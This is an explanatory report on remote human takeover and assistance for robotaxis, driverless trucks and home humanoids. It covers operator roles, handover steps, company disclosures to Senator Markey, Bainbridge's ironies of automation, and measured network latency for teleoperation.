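# Remote human takeover when robot autonomy fails

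## What remote takeover is and how a handover runs

An autonomous robot moves under the control of its own software. Eventually it meets something the software cannot handle, such as a trench across the pavement, a sleeve that has slipped under the table, or a pan with a loose handle. Many companies that run such robots therefore keep people at a control desk, sometimes in another city, who can help over a data link. Remote fallback means any arrangement in which a person elsewhere helps or takes over when a robot cannot go on by itself. That person is the operator, whatever their job title.

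In remote takeover, the operator directly commands the robot's motion. For a vehicle, this is remote driving. Remote assistance leaves the robot's software in control of the motion while the operator answers questions or suggests a path. Companies often use the older engineering word "teleoperation", which usually means takeover but sometimes covers both.

In late 2026, remote operators back up robotaxis, driverless trucks, delivery drones, warehouse robots and the first humanoids in homes and factories. Robots that travel are much further along than robots that handle objects. Epoch AI, a research institute, found in a 2026 review of robot capabilities that companies had commercially deployed autonomous navigation, but not robots that can do most industrial and household tasks autonomously.

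Generalist robots do much of the household work. These robots, often humanoid, run a learned policy (a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements) meant to handle many tasks in many places. They still fail often. The American maker Figure reported in September 2026 that its humanoids completed 56% of household trials in 30 homes that were new to them, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Figure ran the trials itself and counted only whole tasks, so the other 44% may include near misses, but a person would still have to finish those tasks.

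### The ladder of human roles

The term "remote takeover" covers quite different operator jobs. The table lists them from least to most operator intervention, with an invented but typical example of each.

| What the operator does | Who controls the motion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a question | The robot's software | A robotaxi waits behind a lorry, and the operator confirms that the lorry is parked |
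| Chooses a path | The robot's software | A delivery robot meets roadworks on the pavement, and the operator marks a way round |
| Approves a plan | The robot's software, once the operator agrees | A warehouse robot proposes an order for unloading a leaning stack of boxes, and the operator accepts or rejects it |
| Nudges at low speed | The operator, under a tight speed limit | A driverless truck has stopped across a lane, and the operator creeps it onto the shoulder |
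| Takes full direct control | The operator | A humanoid copies the arm and hand movements of a person in a VR headset |

Remote assistance becomes takeover when the person goes beyond approving the robot's plan and moves the robot directly, even by a nudge. Delay matters more in takeover. An answer that arrives two seconds late makes a robotaxi wait two seconds, but a hand movement that late may close the robot's fingers where a cup used to be. Robotaxi companies mostly use remote assistance. *Shared Autonomy Over Teleoperation*, by the investor research firm Sacra, describes Waymo's agents as giving context while the car stays in control.

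Humanoid makers go furthest, letting a person control the robot's whole body. In November 2026, Unitree, one of the two largest makers by volume, showed a system that does this through sensors strapped to the person's arms, legs and torso. The robot threw punches and did a somersault under this control.

Even under full remote control, the operator does not do everything. Tau Robotics sends humanoid cleaners into San Francisco homes, and Mugglehead's *Remote-controlled humanoid robots start cleaning homes in San Francisco* describes a trained operator who controls the robot in real time while AI helps with balance and motors. A walking robot is always slightly off balance, and a person watching through a headset cannot easily make the constant small corrections that keep it upright. Full control of a legged humanoid therefore still depends on software in the robot, and the operator can do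 little if that software fails.

### Watching all the time, or waiting for a call

Operators also differ, at every level of the ladder, in how they divide their attention. Some watch one robot the whole time it is working, while others do something else, or help other robots, until a request comes in.

Tau's operators watch. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reported in August 2026 that technicians in VR goggles supervise the AI, step in when a robot gets stuck, and look out for people who come too close. (The two accounts of Tau differ on how much the AI does by itself. Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, told CBS that mostly humans direct the robot for now, down to where it should vacuum.)

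Weave Robotics, also of San Francisco, runs something closer to an on-call service. Its stationary robot, Isaac 0, folds laundry by itself until it gets a difficult garment or makes an error it cannot correct. A Weave specialist then looks through the cameras and makes a 5-to-10-second adjustment, according to RobotDyn's *Weave Robotics’ Isaac 0*.

A robot can also move from constant human control to occasional help as it learns. In November, the Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) announced AIR, a factory humanoid that starts every job under a human operator. The company's software learns from the recorded runs until AIR can do the task alone, "typically within a month". The operator then remains available to help with situations the robot has not seen before.

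Someone who watches a single robot already knows what was happening when the trouble began, but the company has to pay one person per robot. Someone on call can serve several robots but starts each case without that knowledge. The on-call arrangement makes remote fallback attractive as a business, and it also depends most on the handover.

### A handover, step by step

Suppose a home humanoid robot has lifted a pan of hot water halfway off the hob when the handle starts to turn in its grip. This example follows the steps an on-call service has to take, in order.

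The software must first detect that something is wrong, for instance because the force on the fingers or the tilt of the pan on camera does not match what it predicted. It may then try to fix the problem without human help. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this sort, built at Stanford and Caltech, in which a vision-language model (a model that takes in images and text) directs a Unitree humanoid in a kitchen it has not seen before. The model receives the outcome of each action and can choose a different next step after a failure. Detection goes wrong when the software misses the slip, detects it only after the water is already moving, or keeps retrying a grip that gets worse each time.

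Next the robot needs a holding state, a stable condition it can reach by itself and maintain while it waits. The vehicle industry calls this a minimal-risk condition, and for a car it usually means stopping. The choice is harder for a robot holding a pan of hot water. If it freezes, it keeps holding the water over the floor by a slipping handle. If it lowers the pan, it may miss the hob. Tau's operators have a "safety mode" that makes the robot lie down on the floor, which is sensible when it is holding a duster but not when it is holding a pan. Lying down and getting up again is also risky. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that humanoids are heavy, can fall, and may thrash about as they try to rise. AIR runs on wheels, which makes standing still much easier, but it would still need a safe way to deal with the pan.

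The robot then sends a request, ideally with a few seconds of video and a note of what it was trying to do. If the home Wi-Fi is down, the request can't get out. This is a lost link, and the robot goes back to relying on its holding state. If the request gets through, dispatch software has to match it to an operator who is free, trained for this robot and allowed to work in this home. All the operators may be busy, most likely when one cause, such as a faulty software update, has stopped many robots at once. If the service requires the owner's permission, that may also be missing when the owner is out.

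Once an operator accepts, the robot streams its view. Latency, the delay on the link, then occurs in both directions, because the picture takes time to reach the operator and the command takes time to travel back. Makers' latency figures need careful reading. In UA.News' *Unitree Robotics' Chinese humanoid robot, the Embodied Avatar V3.0 Guardian*, Unitree's own post gives a delay of 80 milliseconds and a 99.8% match between the person's movements and the robot's, but these numbers come from different settings. The faster setting has a delay of 80 milliseconds and a 99.5% match, while the standard setting has a delay of about 100 milliseconds and a 99.8% match. Unitree has not disclosed how it measured the delay or the match.

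Even with a picture on the screen, the operator has to build situational awareness, which means perceiving what is around the robot, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. The operator may need to know whether the burner is on, how full the pan is or whether a child is behind the robot. In *Teleoperation in robotics*, an explainer from the Singapore public-safety technology agency HTX, Chew (2025) writes that this kind of work requires two cameras for depth, a robot body that closely mirrors human movement, and touch feedback. Without touch feedback, the operator can pick up an object with a robot arm but cannot tell how hard the arm is squeezing. Many operators lack some of this equipment. Rudin (2026), in *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development*, writes that operators cannot feel what they touch or judge depth reliably, so they move slowly and overcorrect.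 Rudin has a commercial reason to think so because he runs a company that trains robots mainly in simulation, but he and Chew agree about touch and depth.

The operator then tips the pan level and sets it down. Takeover time is the time from the request to this first effective action. The operator can make things worse by acting on an out-of-date picture or by gripping too hard. Direct human control does not guarantee skill. Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes an early press trial of the humanoid NEO in which a person in a VR headset controlled every movement. The robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

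Last, the operator hands control back. The software must then restart with the pan in a new place and the arm in a pose outside its plan. It may resume the old plan and lift the pan by its loose handle again. The operator may also release control a moment before the software takes over, leaving neither in control of the robot during the gap.

Humanoid's *Fallback Strategy*, a short explanation from a maker of humanoid robots, calls the whole sequence "seamless" and says the operator intervenes "instantly". Weave's figure of 5 to 10 seconds shows that a correction can be short, but Weave gives no separate figure for the wait beforehand. A long wait would also matter little when folding a shirt.

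### What humanoid makers disclose

The fullest public account of remote help in a home comes from 1X, the American company with Norwegian roots that makes NEO. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced the robot in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month, and said that from the first day it would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night. For chores NEO does not know, the owner can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it. According to 1X's *NEO* product page, the robot works autonomously by default, and in "Scheduled Expert Mode" the Expert can "remotely supervise its actions at scheduled times", so that the chore gets done and the robot learns from it. Owners can also pilot NEO themselves with a phone and a VR headset.

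As 1X describes Expert Mode, an owner who expects a chore to be too hard for NEO books a person for it in advance. Neither the launch statement nor the product page describes an Expert taking over when NEO gets stuck halfway through a chore it was supposed to be able to do.

The wording also leaves it unclear where the Expert belongs on the ladder, since "guide" and "supervise" could mean assistance, but press accounts describe takeover. Smartmania reported that the Expert is a 1X employee in the United States who moves the robot through a VR headset and sees through its two wide-angle cameras. The owner must let the Expert in by voice or phone, and lights on the robot's head change colour while someone is connected. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and lets owners mark rooms as off limits. It also blocks NEO from cooking at first.

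It is less clear how much of the work the Experts will do. Fortune (2025) noted that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a test with a *Wall Street Journal* reporter. The Jerusalem Post reported that Bernt Børnich, the chief executive, acknowledged that remote operators would do most of the work in the initial stage. That seems to conflict with "autonomously by default", but they could both be true if NEO opens doors on its own and operators handle tasks such as laundry. 1X expects to need operators less over time. In January 2026 it presented a model that generates a short video of a task and turns it into movement, though according to Smartmania the model needed twelve seconds of computing for five seconds of motion. The company began production in California in April, and its own employees had priority for the first robots. Some American customers were due to receive theirs by the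 end of the year, so there is little experience yet from paying households.

Other makers have published less. In an FAQ quoted by Reece (2026), Weave promises that its newer robot, Isaac 1, will be autonomous by default "with teleoperation assistance when needed to guarantee we complete tasks". Tau acknowledges that its robots depend on human technicians, whom it hopes to phase out around 2028 or 2029. Unitree tells customers that most tasks will require teleoperation to train the robots, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.

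Promotional videos are a poor guide to whether a robot is acting autonomously. Token Runner, a little-known site, examined ten videos from robot makers in October for *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026). Three, all from Figure, carried a statement that the robot was acting autonomously, one had partial labels, five had no statement either way, and the site did not check the tenth.

1X's launch statement and product page leave out information needed to judge whether the fallback works: the share of chores that need an Expert, the wait for an unscheduled one, the number of robots each Expert covers, and what NEO does if the connection drops during a session. OODA Loop noted that 1X had not specified which functions would be autonomous at launch. Humanoid Guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid home cleaning at $30 an hour* found no fleet size or autonomy figures for Tau in the news report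 it drew on.

The disclosures from 1X, Weave and Tau also cover a small part of the field. Barclays estimates that 90% of the 15,000 humanoids deployed in 2025 went to industrial settings, and China accounted for 97% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, with Agibot and Unitree in the lead, according to The Business Times' *‘My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix’*.

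## Three views of the remote human's role

Robotaxi and driverless-truck companies have publicly disclosed more about their remote operators than humanoid makers have, largely because a US senator asked them to. In February 2026, Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent fourteen questions about remote operators to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office later drew mostly critical conclusions from the answers.

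Companies and researchers, including those in humanoid robotics, disagree about what a remote human should do when a robot's autonomy fails. Some companies hold that the operator only advises and the robot keeps itself safe. Others treat direct takeover as temporary support that a robot needs less as it improves. Some researchers, drawing on an argument from 1983, expect the remote person to be least useful in the emergencies that seem to require one.

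### The operator as adviser

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, has the strictest view of the remote human's role. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) explained that a truck sends a request when it meets something like an unusual road closure, and a specialist replies with information or advice. The truck follows the advice "only if and when it can find a way to do so safely". Specialists cannot steer, brake or accelerate the truck remotely. Interiano presents this limit as a security measure too, because an intruder would have no remote driving controls to use.

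In Aurora's design, the remote specialist gets stuck trucks moving again. Aurora requires that a missing reply, whatever the reason, not affect the truck's safety. The truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. If that works, a dropped link or an absent specialist would only make the delivery late.

Zoox makes the same argument about out-of-date advice. In its letter to Markey, Zoox wrote that its operators do not have to respond in real time to avoid a collision, and that the robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality. It therefore considers connection delay less critical than it would be for remote driving. May Mobility's software can also reject, adjust or postpone a suggestion. But May wrote that its agents approve choices that may take the vehicle "outside of its pre-approved driving behavior". This means a person can approve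 a manoeuvre that the software would not make alone, and critics worry about this kind of decision.

Waymo gave the fullest account. Its agents do not watch vehicles but respond to requests from them. A car sends a request when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed, and an agent certified for that type of request picks it up from a general pool. Tasks range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Each exchange usually lasts seconds, and the car keeps driving and making decisions throughout. Waymo does not design these requests to help with real-time collision avoidance. Its letter gives an example of the software overruling an agent's suggestion, in which a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it, then took the route once the road was clear. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026),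 a blog post published the same day as the letter, presents the argument to the public.

The companies disagree about what the job resembles. Interiano likens Aurora's specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations and a former Navy pilot, rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because a dispatcher follows a flight from beginning to end. Waymo's agents join a trip to answer one question and then leave. This keeps the job narrow, but it also means that an agent knows nothing about the trip up to that point.

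Waymo says its software resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. If so, most requests are precautions, and counting them all would exaggerate how much the cars depend on people. But Waymo gave no figure, and the remaining requests are probably the hardest, since the software had not resolved them by the time an agent replied. The claim also does not show that the software resolved the other requests correctly.

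Waymo rules out remote driving and has its remote staff give the car advice, but it has prepared one tool that lets a person move the car. If a car stops in the lane beside the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained agent in the United States can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph (about 3 km/h), for a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. This is very close to the low-speed nudge on the ladder of human roles. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

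Waymo's description has some outside support. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the remote assistance programme, visited a site for several days, and confirmed that Waymo's practices followed an industry guideline. Waymo says the audit covered training, daily practice and whether the work counted as assistance or driving. It does not mention any test of whether the cars refuse bad advice from agents. Waymo also reports that, over 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. That is good evidence that the cars and helpers together do well on the road, but it doesn't show how much each contributes.

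### Takeover as a bridge

Tesla was the only one of the seven to tell Markey that its operators may drive the car, though not in normal operation. An operator who receives a request can first advise the car, change its destination, reboot its systems or nudge it a short way forward or back. If every other option fails, the operator may take direct control, but only at or below 2 mph and only if the car's software grants access. The car then limits its speed to 10 mph (16 km/h). In its letter, Tesla calls this "the last resort" and says direct input must begin from a standstill, after checks on the connection and the health of the vehicle.

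The practical argument for such a control is that advice helps only if the software can act on it. A car that cannot find a path may sit across a junction however good the advice is. Tesla wants to move such a car promptly, without waiting for a first responder or an employee to reach it. Motional, whose operators can only advise, may have to send field staff when remote help fails. A stopped vehicle is usually safe for the people inside it but can be a hazard to everyone else, and that hazard carries more weight in the bridge view than in the adviser view.

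Humanoid makers have a stronger reason to want takeover, since their robots fail far more often. A maker that waited until its robot could do every chore in every home would have no customers for years, and no recordings from real homes to train on. If a person can take over, the customer's laundry gets folded now, and the maker also gets an example of how to fold a difficult shirt. Weave promises remote help so that its robot always finishes the job, and 1X expects NEO to learn from its Expert sessions. Short corrections make this affordable. In theory, a robot that needs ten seconds of help every ten minutes uses less than 2% of one person's time.

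The word "bridge" implies that the need for remote humans will shrink, but the evidence for this is weaker than the argument. Tesla does not claim this in its letter, and promises to keep building up remote assistance as the service grows. Tau's date for phasing out its technicians is only a target. Embodied AI's month of learning applies to a single factory job, which is much easier to learn than household work.

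The best numbers come from Motional, whose remote agents advise its cars. Unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. In its letter, Motional attributes the fall to better lane changing and avoidance. It also uses its agents' path plans as training data. A specific weakness can evidently almost disappear, but these are shares of all interactions, so they would also fall if other kinds of request had multiplied. Waymo wrote that its requests per mile have dropped "materially", but gave no number. Both companies are describing advice to cars, and their experience may be a poor guide to how fast humanoids will stop needing a person to control their hands.

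Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, expects human involvement to shrink, but slowly. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2025) estimates that engineers had handled 98% of the problem thirty years ago and have worked since then on the last 2%. Rare situations that were not in the training data keep turning up. He expects robotaxis to need people through this decade and probably the next. If he is right, companies need an arrangement that includes people and is safe for many years.

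### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London, made the classic case against counting on a human to take over. She was writing mainly about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

1. Designers consider people unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to monitor the automation and step in when it fails.
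2. Manual skill fades without use. A practised operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions. One who is out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, and cannot easily tell whether the plant or their own handling is at fault.
3. Knowledge fades too. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were living off the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.
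4. A person in control carries a running picture of what the process is doing and where it is heading. This takes time to build, and manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get it. Someone who has to act at once does so on minimal information.
5. Watching does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm must do the watching, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.
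6. The operator cannot check the computer's decisions in real time if the company installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more information.
7. Takeover comes when something has already gone wrong. The operator then needs to be more skilled than average and less busy, and the automation has made them less skilled.

Bainbridge concludes that automation gives the human "a task which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control". The problem gets worse as automation becomes more reliable, because operators get less practice. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, but operators cannot use a simulator to rehearse a fault that nobody has foreseen.

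Some of this applies poorly to remote robot operators. Tesla's operators work through a queue and Waymo's return to a pool between requests, so they do not spend hours watching a screen where nothing happens. Bainbridge acknowledged that frequent alarms keep people in practice. The limits on attention apply more to operators who watch one robot all day, as Tau's do. But her point about the running picture applies even more strongly to on-call staff, because they may be seeing a street or kitchen for the first time, while a plant operator already knew the plant.

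She also described two situations in which the human need not step in. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. Aurora and Zoox propose nearly this when they have a vehicle pull over by itself. If a failure unfolds in seconds, the system needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. The hard cases lie between these two. An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop, and neither can a humanoid holding a pan of hot water. Bainbridge's argument is therefore compatible with the adviser design for vehicles that can stop safely, but it counts heavily against takeover as the safety plan for robots that cannot.

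Researchers have kept returning to her paper. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, examined three technology-dependent fields to find where the ironies persisted. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that the usual remedies, including training and written procedures, can enlarge the problem they were meant to reduce. Much of what the seven companies told Markey was about such remedies: licence checks, drug tests, break schedules and, at Waymo, retraining every six months. These rules are sensible for any control room, but they don't give an operator more time or a better view.

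### Cummings and Koopman on remote operation

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, flew for the US Navy for nine years while computers were taking over parts of the cockpit. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she recalls military accidents involving miscommunication between pilots and machines. "You're not sure who's in control," she says. Remote operation can create the same doubt at every handover, and an operator who is not in the cab or kitchen cannot resolve it by feeling the controls.

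Cummings argues that driverless cars, like military drones, need remote supervisors, and that their makers should learn from early mistakes with drones. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) reports her warning that a communication delay or a stressed operator could lead to deaths. Bainbridge's operators sat in the plant, in a room wired to the instruments. A remote operator depends on a link that may be slow or fail, and is under the most strain in an emergency.

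Koopman argues that before a remote person can help, the robot's software has to detect that it can't handle the situation, respond safely and request help in time. A robot that fails to recognise a pedestrian, and doesn't detect that failure, won't send a request. He thinks many robotaxi incidents happened because the car did not detect that it needed to request help.

Then the person needs time. Koopman thinks the often-quoted ten seconds may be enough to take the wheel on an empty, straight highway. If the car calls because several things are going wrong in front of it, he suggests 45 seconds or a minute, and possibly more for someone with poor night video and no sense of the vehicle's movement. These are his estimates, not measurements. He concludes that an occasional driver may be able to help reliably only after the computer has brought the vehicle to a stable state. Aurora and Zoox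 say something very similar about their own designs.

In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman disagrees with those companies about what the adviser's answer can do. Koopman's test is whether the remote person's decision can harm someone, not whether that person has a steering wheel. Operators may have to judge whether a light is red, whether a shape on the road is a person, or whether a car can move after a crash that may have involved a pedestrian. In January 2024 a Waymo in San Francisco entered a junction on red after a remote operator gave it the wrong instruction, and a moped rider with a green light fell and slid. No injuries were reported. Markey's office doubts that the software ignores dangerous advice, citing a later case in which a Waymo passed a stopped school bus after an operator gave it a wrong answer.

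In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman extends the point to robots in general. He distinguishes a supervisor, who must notice trouble unprompted, from a person who decides or approves when the system prompts them. He tells the companies that this person shares responsibility for safety if their answer changes what the robot does, and that the request was a waste of time if it doesn't.

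The dilemma does not apply to every case. An operator can change a car's route by telling it to go left around a parked lorry, while the car's own sensors still prevent it from hitting a cyclist. Here the human affects progress and the software protects against collision, as the companies claim. But the car has no such protection when the operator supplies a fact it could not determine itself, such as the colour of a traffic light. The adviser view therefore holds for some questions and fails for others, and its overall strength depends on how often each kind arises.

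Koopman wants to keep people in the role. In Axios' *Future of Mobility*, he credits humans with "an amazing ability to muddle through a novel situation", which is where he thinks machine learning is at its worst. He wants companies to staff, train and equip operators with the understanding that their mistakes can hurt someone. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, he calls the letters to Markey "really problematic" where they imply that the operators have no responsibility for safety.

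### The missing intervention rates

Markey asked each company how often remote sessions occur, per mile or per trip, and what proportion change the vehicle's plan. According to his office, all seven refused to disclose how often their operators intervene. The table shows what each company wrote about this in its letter and the most its operators can do.

| Company | The most an operator can do | Answer on frequency |
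|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | It "varies" |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a driving choice | Constantly changing, not comparable between companies, confidential |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest a path | Gave the changing share of one type of request, but no rate |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | Details could compromise security, privacy or trade secrets |
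| Tesla | Drive at up to 10 mph | Skipped the question and cited trade secrets in general |
| Waymo | Advise, or prompt a 2 mph creep onto the shoulder | Falling per mile, but the figures are trade secrets |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Did not address it |

Some of these reasons have merit. May Mobility is right that companies count sessions differently, and a car that often requests help out of caution may be safer than one that seldom does. Koopman warns that tracking requests can damage safety if managers push to reduce them. Waymo adds that the number of requests is "not material" because its software resolves most of them before a person does. But Markey had also asked for the share of sessions in which a person's input changed the plan, and Waymo's objection does not apply to that figure.

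Outsiders cannot test the adviser view's central claim, that the human is a convenience, without knowing how often an answer changed what the vehicle did, how often the software rejected an answer, and how many answers supplied a fact that the vehicle could not check. A regulator could also directly test the claim that the software rejects wrong answers, by having operators give deliberately wrong ones on a closed course and counting how many the vehicle acts on.

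Testing the bridge view requires a yearly record of takeovers per hour of work, for the same tasks in similar places. A falling rate would support the view only if the company also published the cases in which the robot should have asked for help and didn't, because the rate would also fall if the robot had become overconfident. No humanoid maker covered so far has published such a record either.

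### Where the views part

Aurora and Zoox agree with critics such as Koopman that a remote person cannot be relied on to prevent a collision that is seconds away, and that the robot therefore has to stabilise itself first. They disagree mostly about factual questions.

The adviser design needs software that detects when it cannot handle a situation, and a safe place for the robot to wait for the human's answer. A truck can often use the shoulder, although Markey's office objects that the companies assume the vehicle can get there without guidance. A humanoid halfway through a task may have no safe place to wait.

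Takeover depends on whether the network can carry control signals, how quickly an operator who missed the previous minute can understand the scene, and what happens to operators as robots improve. On the bridge view, rarer interventions are simply progress. Bainbridge's reasoning implies that the remaining interventions will get harder, because operators will have had less recent practice. A company could keep its operators in practice by assigning each one more robots as requests become rarer. But a power cut or an earthquake, the cases Koopman worries about, could then stop hundreds of robots at once and leave each operator with a longer queue.

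## Whether the network can carry control

Remote takeover depends on how long video takes to reach the operator and commands take to reach the robot, and the mobile network may cause only a small part of that delay.

### Where half a second goes

In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026), Provost, Hawlader and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg timed the whole loop on a research car. They put motion sensors on the operator's steering wheel and the car's, a light in front of the car's camera, and a light sensor on the operator's monitor. Over a commercial 5G network, the loop took an average of 499 milliseconds, with 193 for the picture to reach the operator and 306 for the steering command to turn the car's steering wheel.

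| Stage | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Camera captures a frame and passes it on | about 120 ms |
| Car's computer prepares the video | 39 ms |
| Network carries the video to the operator | 15 ms |
| Operator's computer processes the video | 11 ms |
| Monitor displays it | 8 ms |
| Operator's steering wheel registers a movement | 5 ms |
| Computers at both ends process the command | 20 ms |
| Network carries the command to the car | 10 ms |
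| Car turns its steering | about 270 ms |

Systems normally compress the video at the second stage and unpack it at the fourth. The two largest figures, for the camera and the car's steering, are the least certain because the team could not time either directly. It assigned each the time left after subtracting the other stages.

The network accounted for only about 25 of the 499 milliseconds, but conditions were favourable, since the car stood still in a car park and the operator's station was in a nearby building. A distant control centre increases the network delay. *5G Network Architecture and Configuration Choices to Support Teleoperated Driving at Scale* (2026) divides that delay into the parts due to the radio link, the transport network, the carrier's core network, and the connection from there to the control centre's server. A company can reduce the last part by putting its server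 near the mast, but this helps little if the operator is far from both.

Other tests also found that the video equipment adds more delay than the network. In *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026), most camera-to-screen delays were between 150 and 160 milliseconds, while 5G typically added 18 to 20. Camera-to-screen figures are common in this field but can mislead because they leave out the car's response. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues measured an average camera-to-screen delay of 202 milliseconds and concluded that it allows safe remote driving below 20 km/h. Provost and colleagues later used the same vehicle set-up and found about 300 milliseconds more on the steering side, so the 20 km/h judgement is based on less than half of the total delay.

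The robot keeps moving during the delay. The next table shows how far it travels at constant speed, not counting the operator's reaction time or braking distance.

| | 150 ms | 300 ms | 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle at 8 mph (13 km/h) | 0.5 m | 1.1 m | 1.8 m |
| Vehicle at 30 mph (48 km/h) | 2.0 m | 4.0 m | 6.7 m |
| Vehicle at 60 mph (97 km/h) | 4.0 m | 8.0 m | 13.4 m |
| Robot hand at 0.5 m/s | 7.5 cm | 15 cm | 25 cm |

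At Tesla's 10 mph limit for direct control, a car travels 2.2 metres during a half-second delay, which a careful operator can allow for on a clear road. At 60 mph, it travels about three car lengths. The robot hand moves more slowly but works much closer to objects, and a delay of even 150 milliseconds puts it out of position by roughly the width of a cup.

### Uneven delay and lost packets

People can learn to allow for a steady delay. A driver who knows the car responds half a second late can start each turn half a second early. If the delay jumps between 100 and 600 milliseconds, no fixed allowance works, and the driver is likely to overcorrect.

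The average delay can hide this problem. If 99 of every 100 video frames take 100 milliseconds to arrive and the other takes 600, the average is only 105 milliseconds, but at 20 frames a second the picture freezes about once every five seconds. Software can smooth the video by holding back the early frames, but this makes every frame as late as the slow ones.

The choice is similar when packets (the small units in which networks send data) are lost. The software can request the missing data again, which adds a delay of at least one round trip, or continue without it. Compressed video mostly records changes from the previous frame, so missing data can smear the picture until the next complete frame arrives. If a command is lost, the robot may keep following the previous one.

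Mobile networks do vary this much. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) cites urban driving tests over 4G in the United States with an average network delay of 82 milliseconds and a standard deviation of about 30 milliseconds. It also cites an American measurement of up to 358 milliseconds. *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (Neumeier, 2023) reports measurements of German networks from moving cars and concludes that remote driving was possible in principle, but that the networks varied too much to rely on it at all times.

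### The 300-millisecond figure

Senator Edward J. Markey's office warned that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The warning is based on a 2019 simulator experiment by Neumeier and colleagues, which Neumeier includes in his thesis.

Twenty-eight licensed drivers, all new to remote driving, sat at three monitors with a steering wheel and pedals. They wove between pylons, followed a winding road and parked between two cars, each time with an added round-trip delay of 0, 300 or 600 milliseconds, split equally between the two directions. The equipment itself added 67 milliseconds to the round trip.

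Lane position became less steady as the delay grew, but only the 600-millisecond round trip was clearly different from no delay. Drivers' median speed between the pylons fell from 20 km/h to 18 and then 15 with longer delays, and the effect was significant even at 300 milliseconds. Delay had no significant effect on parking, which was done at about 4 km/h. Participants' overall workload score rose from 4.5 to 7.5 and then 13 with longer delays, and they ended the study less confident about driving remotely.

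Neumeier concludes that trained operators could manage with a round trip below 300 milliseconds. That is a reasonable design target, but the experiment did not measure danger, because the simulated roads had no other traffic and nobody could get hurt. The untrained drivers in the experiment may also have done worse than professionals would.

The experiment gives only weak support to the idea that uneven delay is worse than steady delay. On a separate course where the delay changed from one stretch to the next, lane position was significantly less steady than on the winding road without delay, but the difference from the winding road with constant delay was not significant. Because the course was different and people drove it faster, the comparison is weak evidence either way. Still, 17 of the 28 participants complained that the changing delay was unpredictable, and Neumeier notes that other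 researchers had found constant delay easier to drive with.

The 300-millisecond limit covers the delay in both directions, but most of the figures companies gave Markey's office are explicitly one-way. The last column of the table adds the two delays, assuming they are equal where the company gave only one number. Motional's figures show that the delays in each direction can differ a lot.

| Company | Delay reported | Both directions together |
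|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | Median about 150 ms | About 300 ms |
| Waymo, Philippines | Median about 250 ms | About 500 ms |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, worst case 500 ms | 200–280 ms, worst case 1,000 ms |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 ms | 666 ms, if the figure is one-way |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 400 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | 380 ms |
| Aurora | None | – |
| Tesla | None | – |

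Only May Mobility's usual delay is below 300 milliseconds, but a limit for remote driving does not apply to these five companies because they do not drive their cars remotely. Tesla's operators can drive remotely at low speed, so the limit applies to Tesla, but it gave no figure for its delay.

The companies may also have measured latency differently. Waymo's letter defines it as the time to transmit information between the agent and the car, so its figures may leave out delays from the camera and the car's response. Markey had asked about longer intervals, from a car's request until a person starts to deal with it, and from that person's input until the car acts. Waymo answered that a request takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the agent's thinking time.

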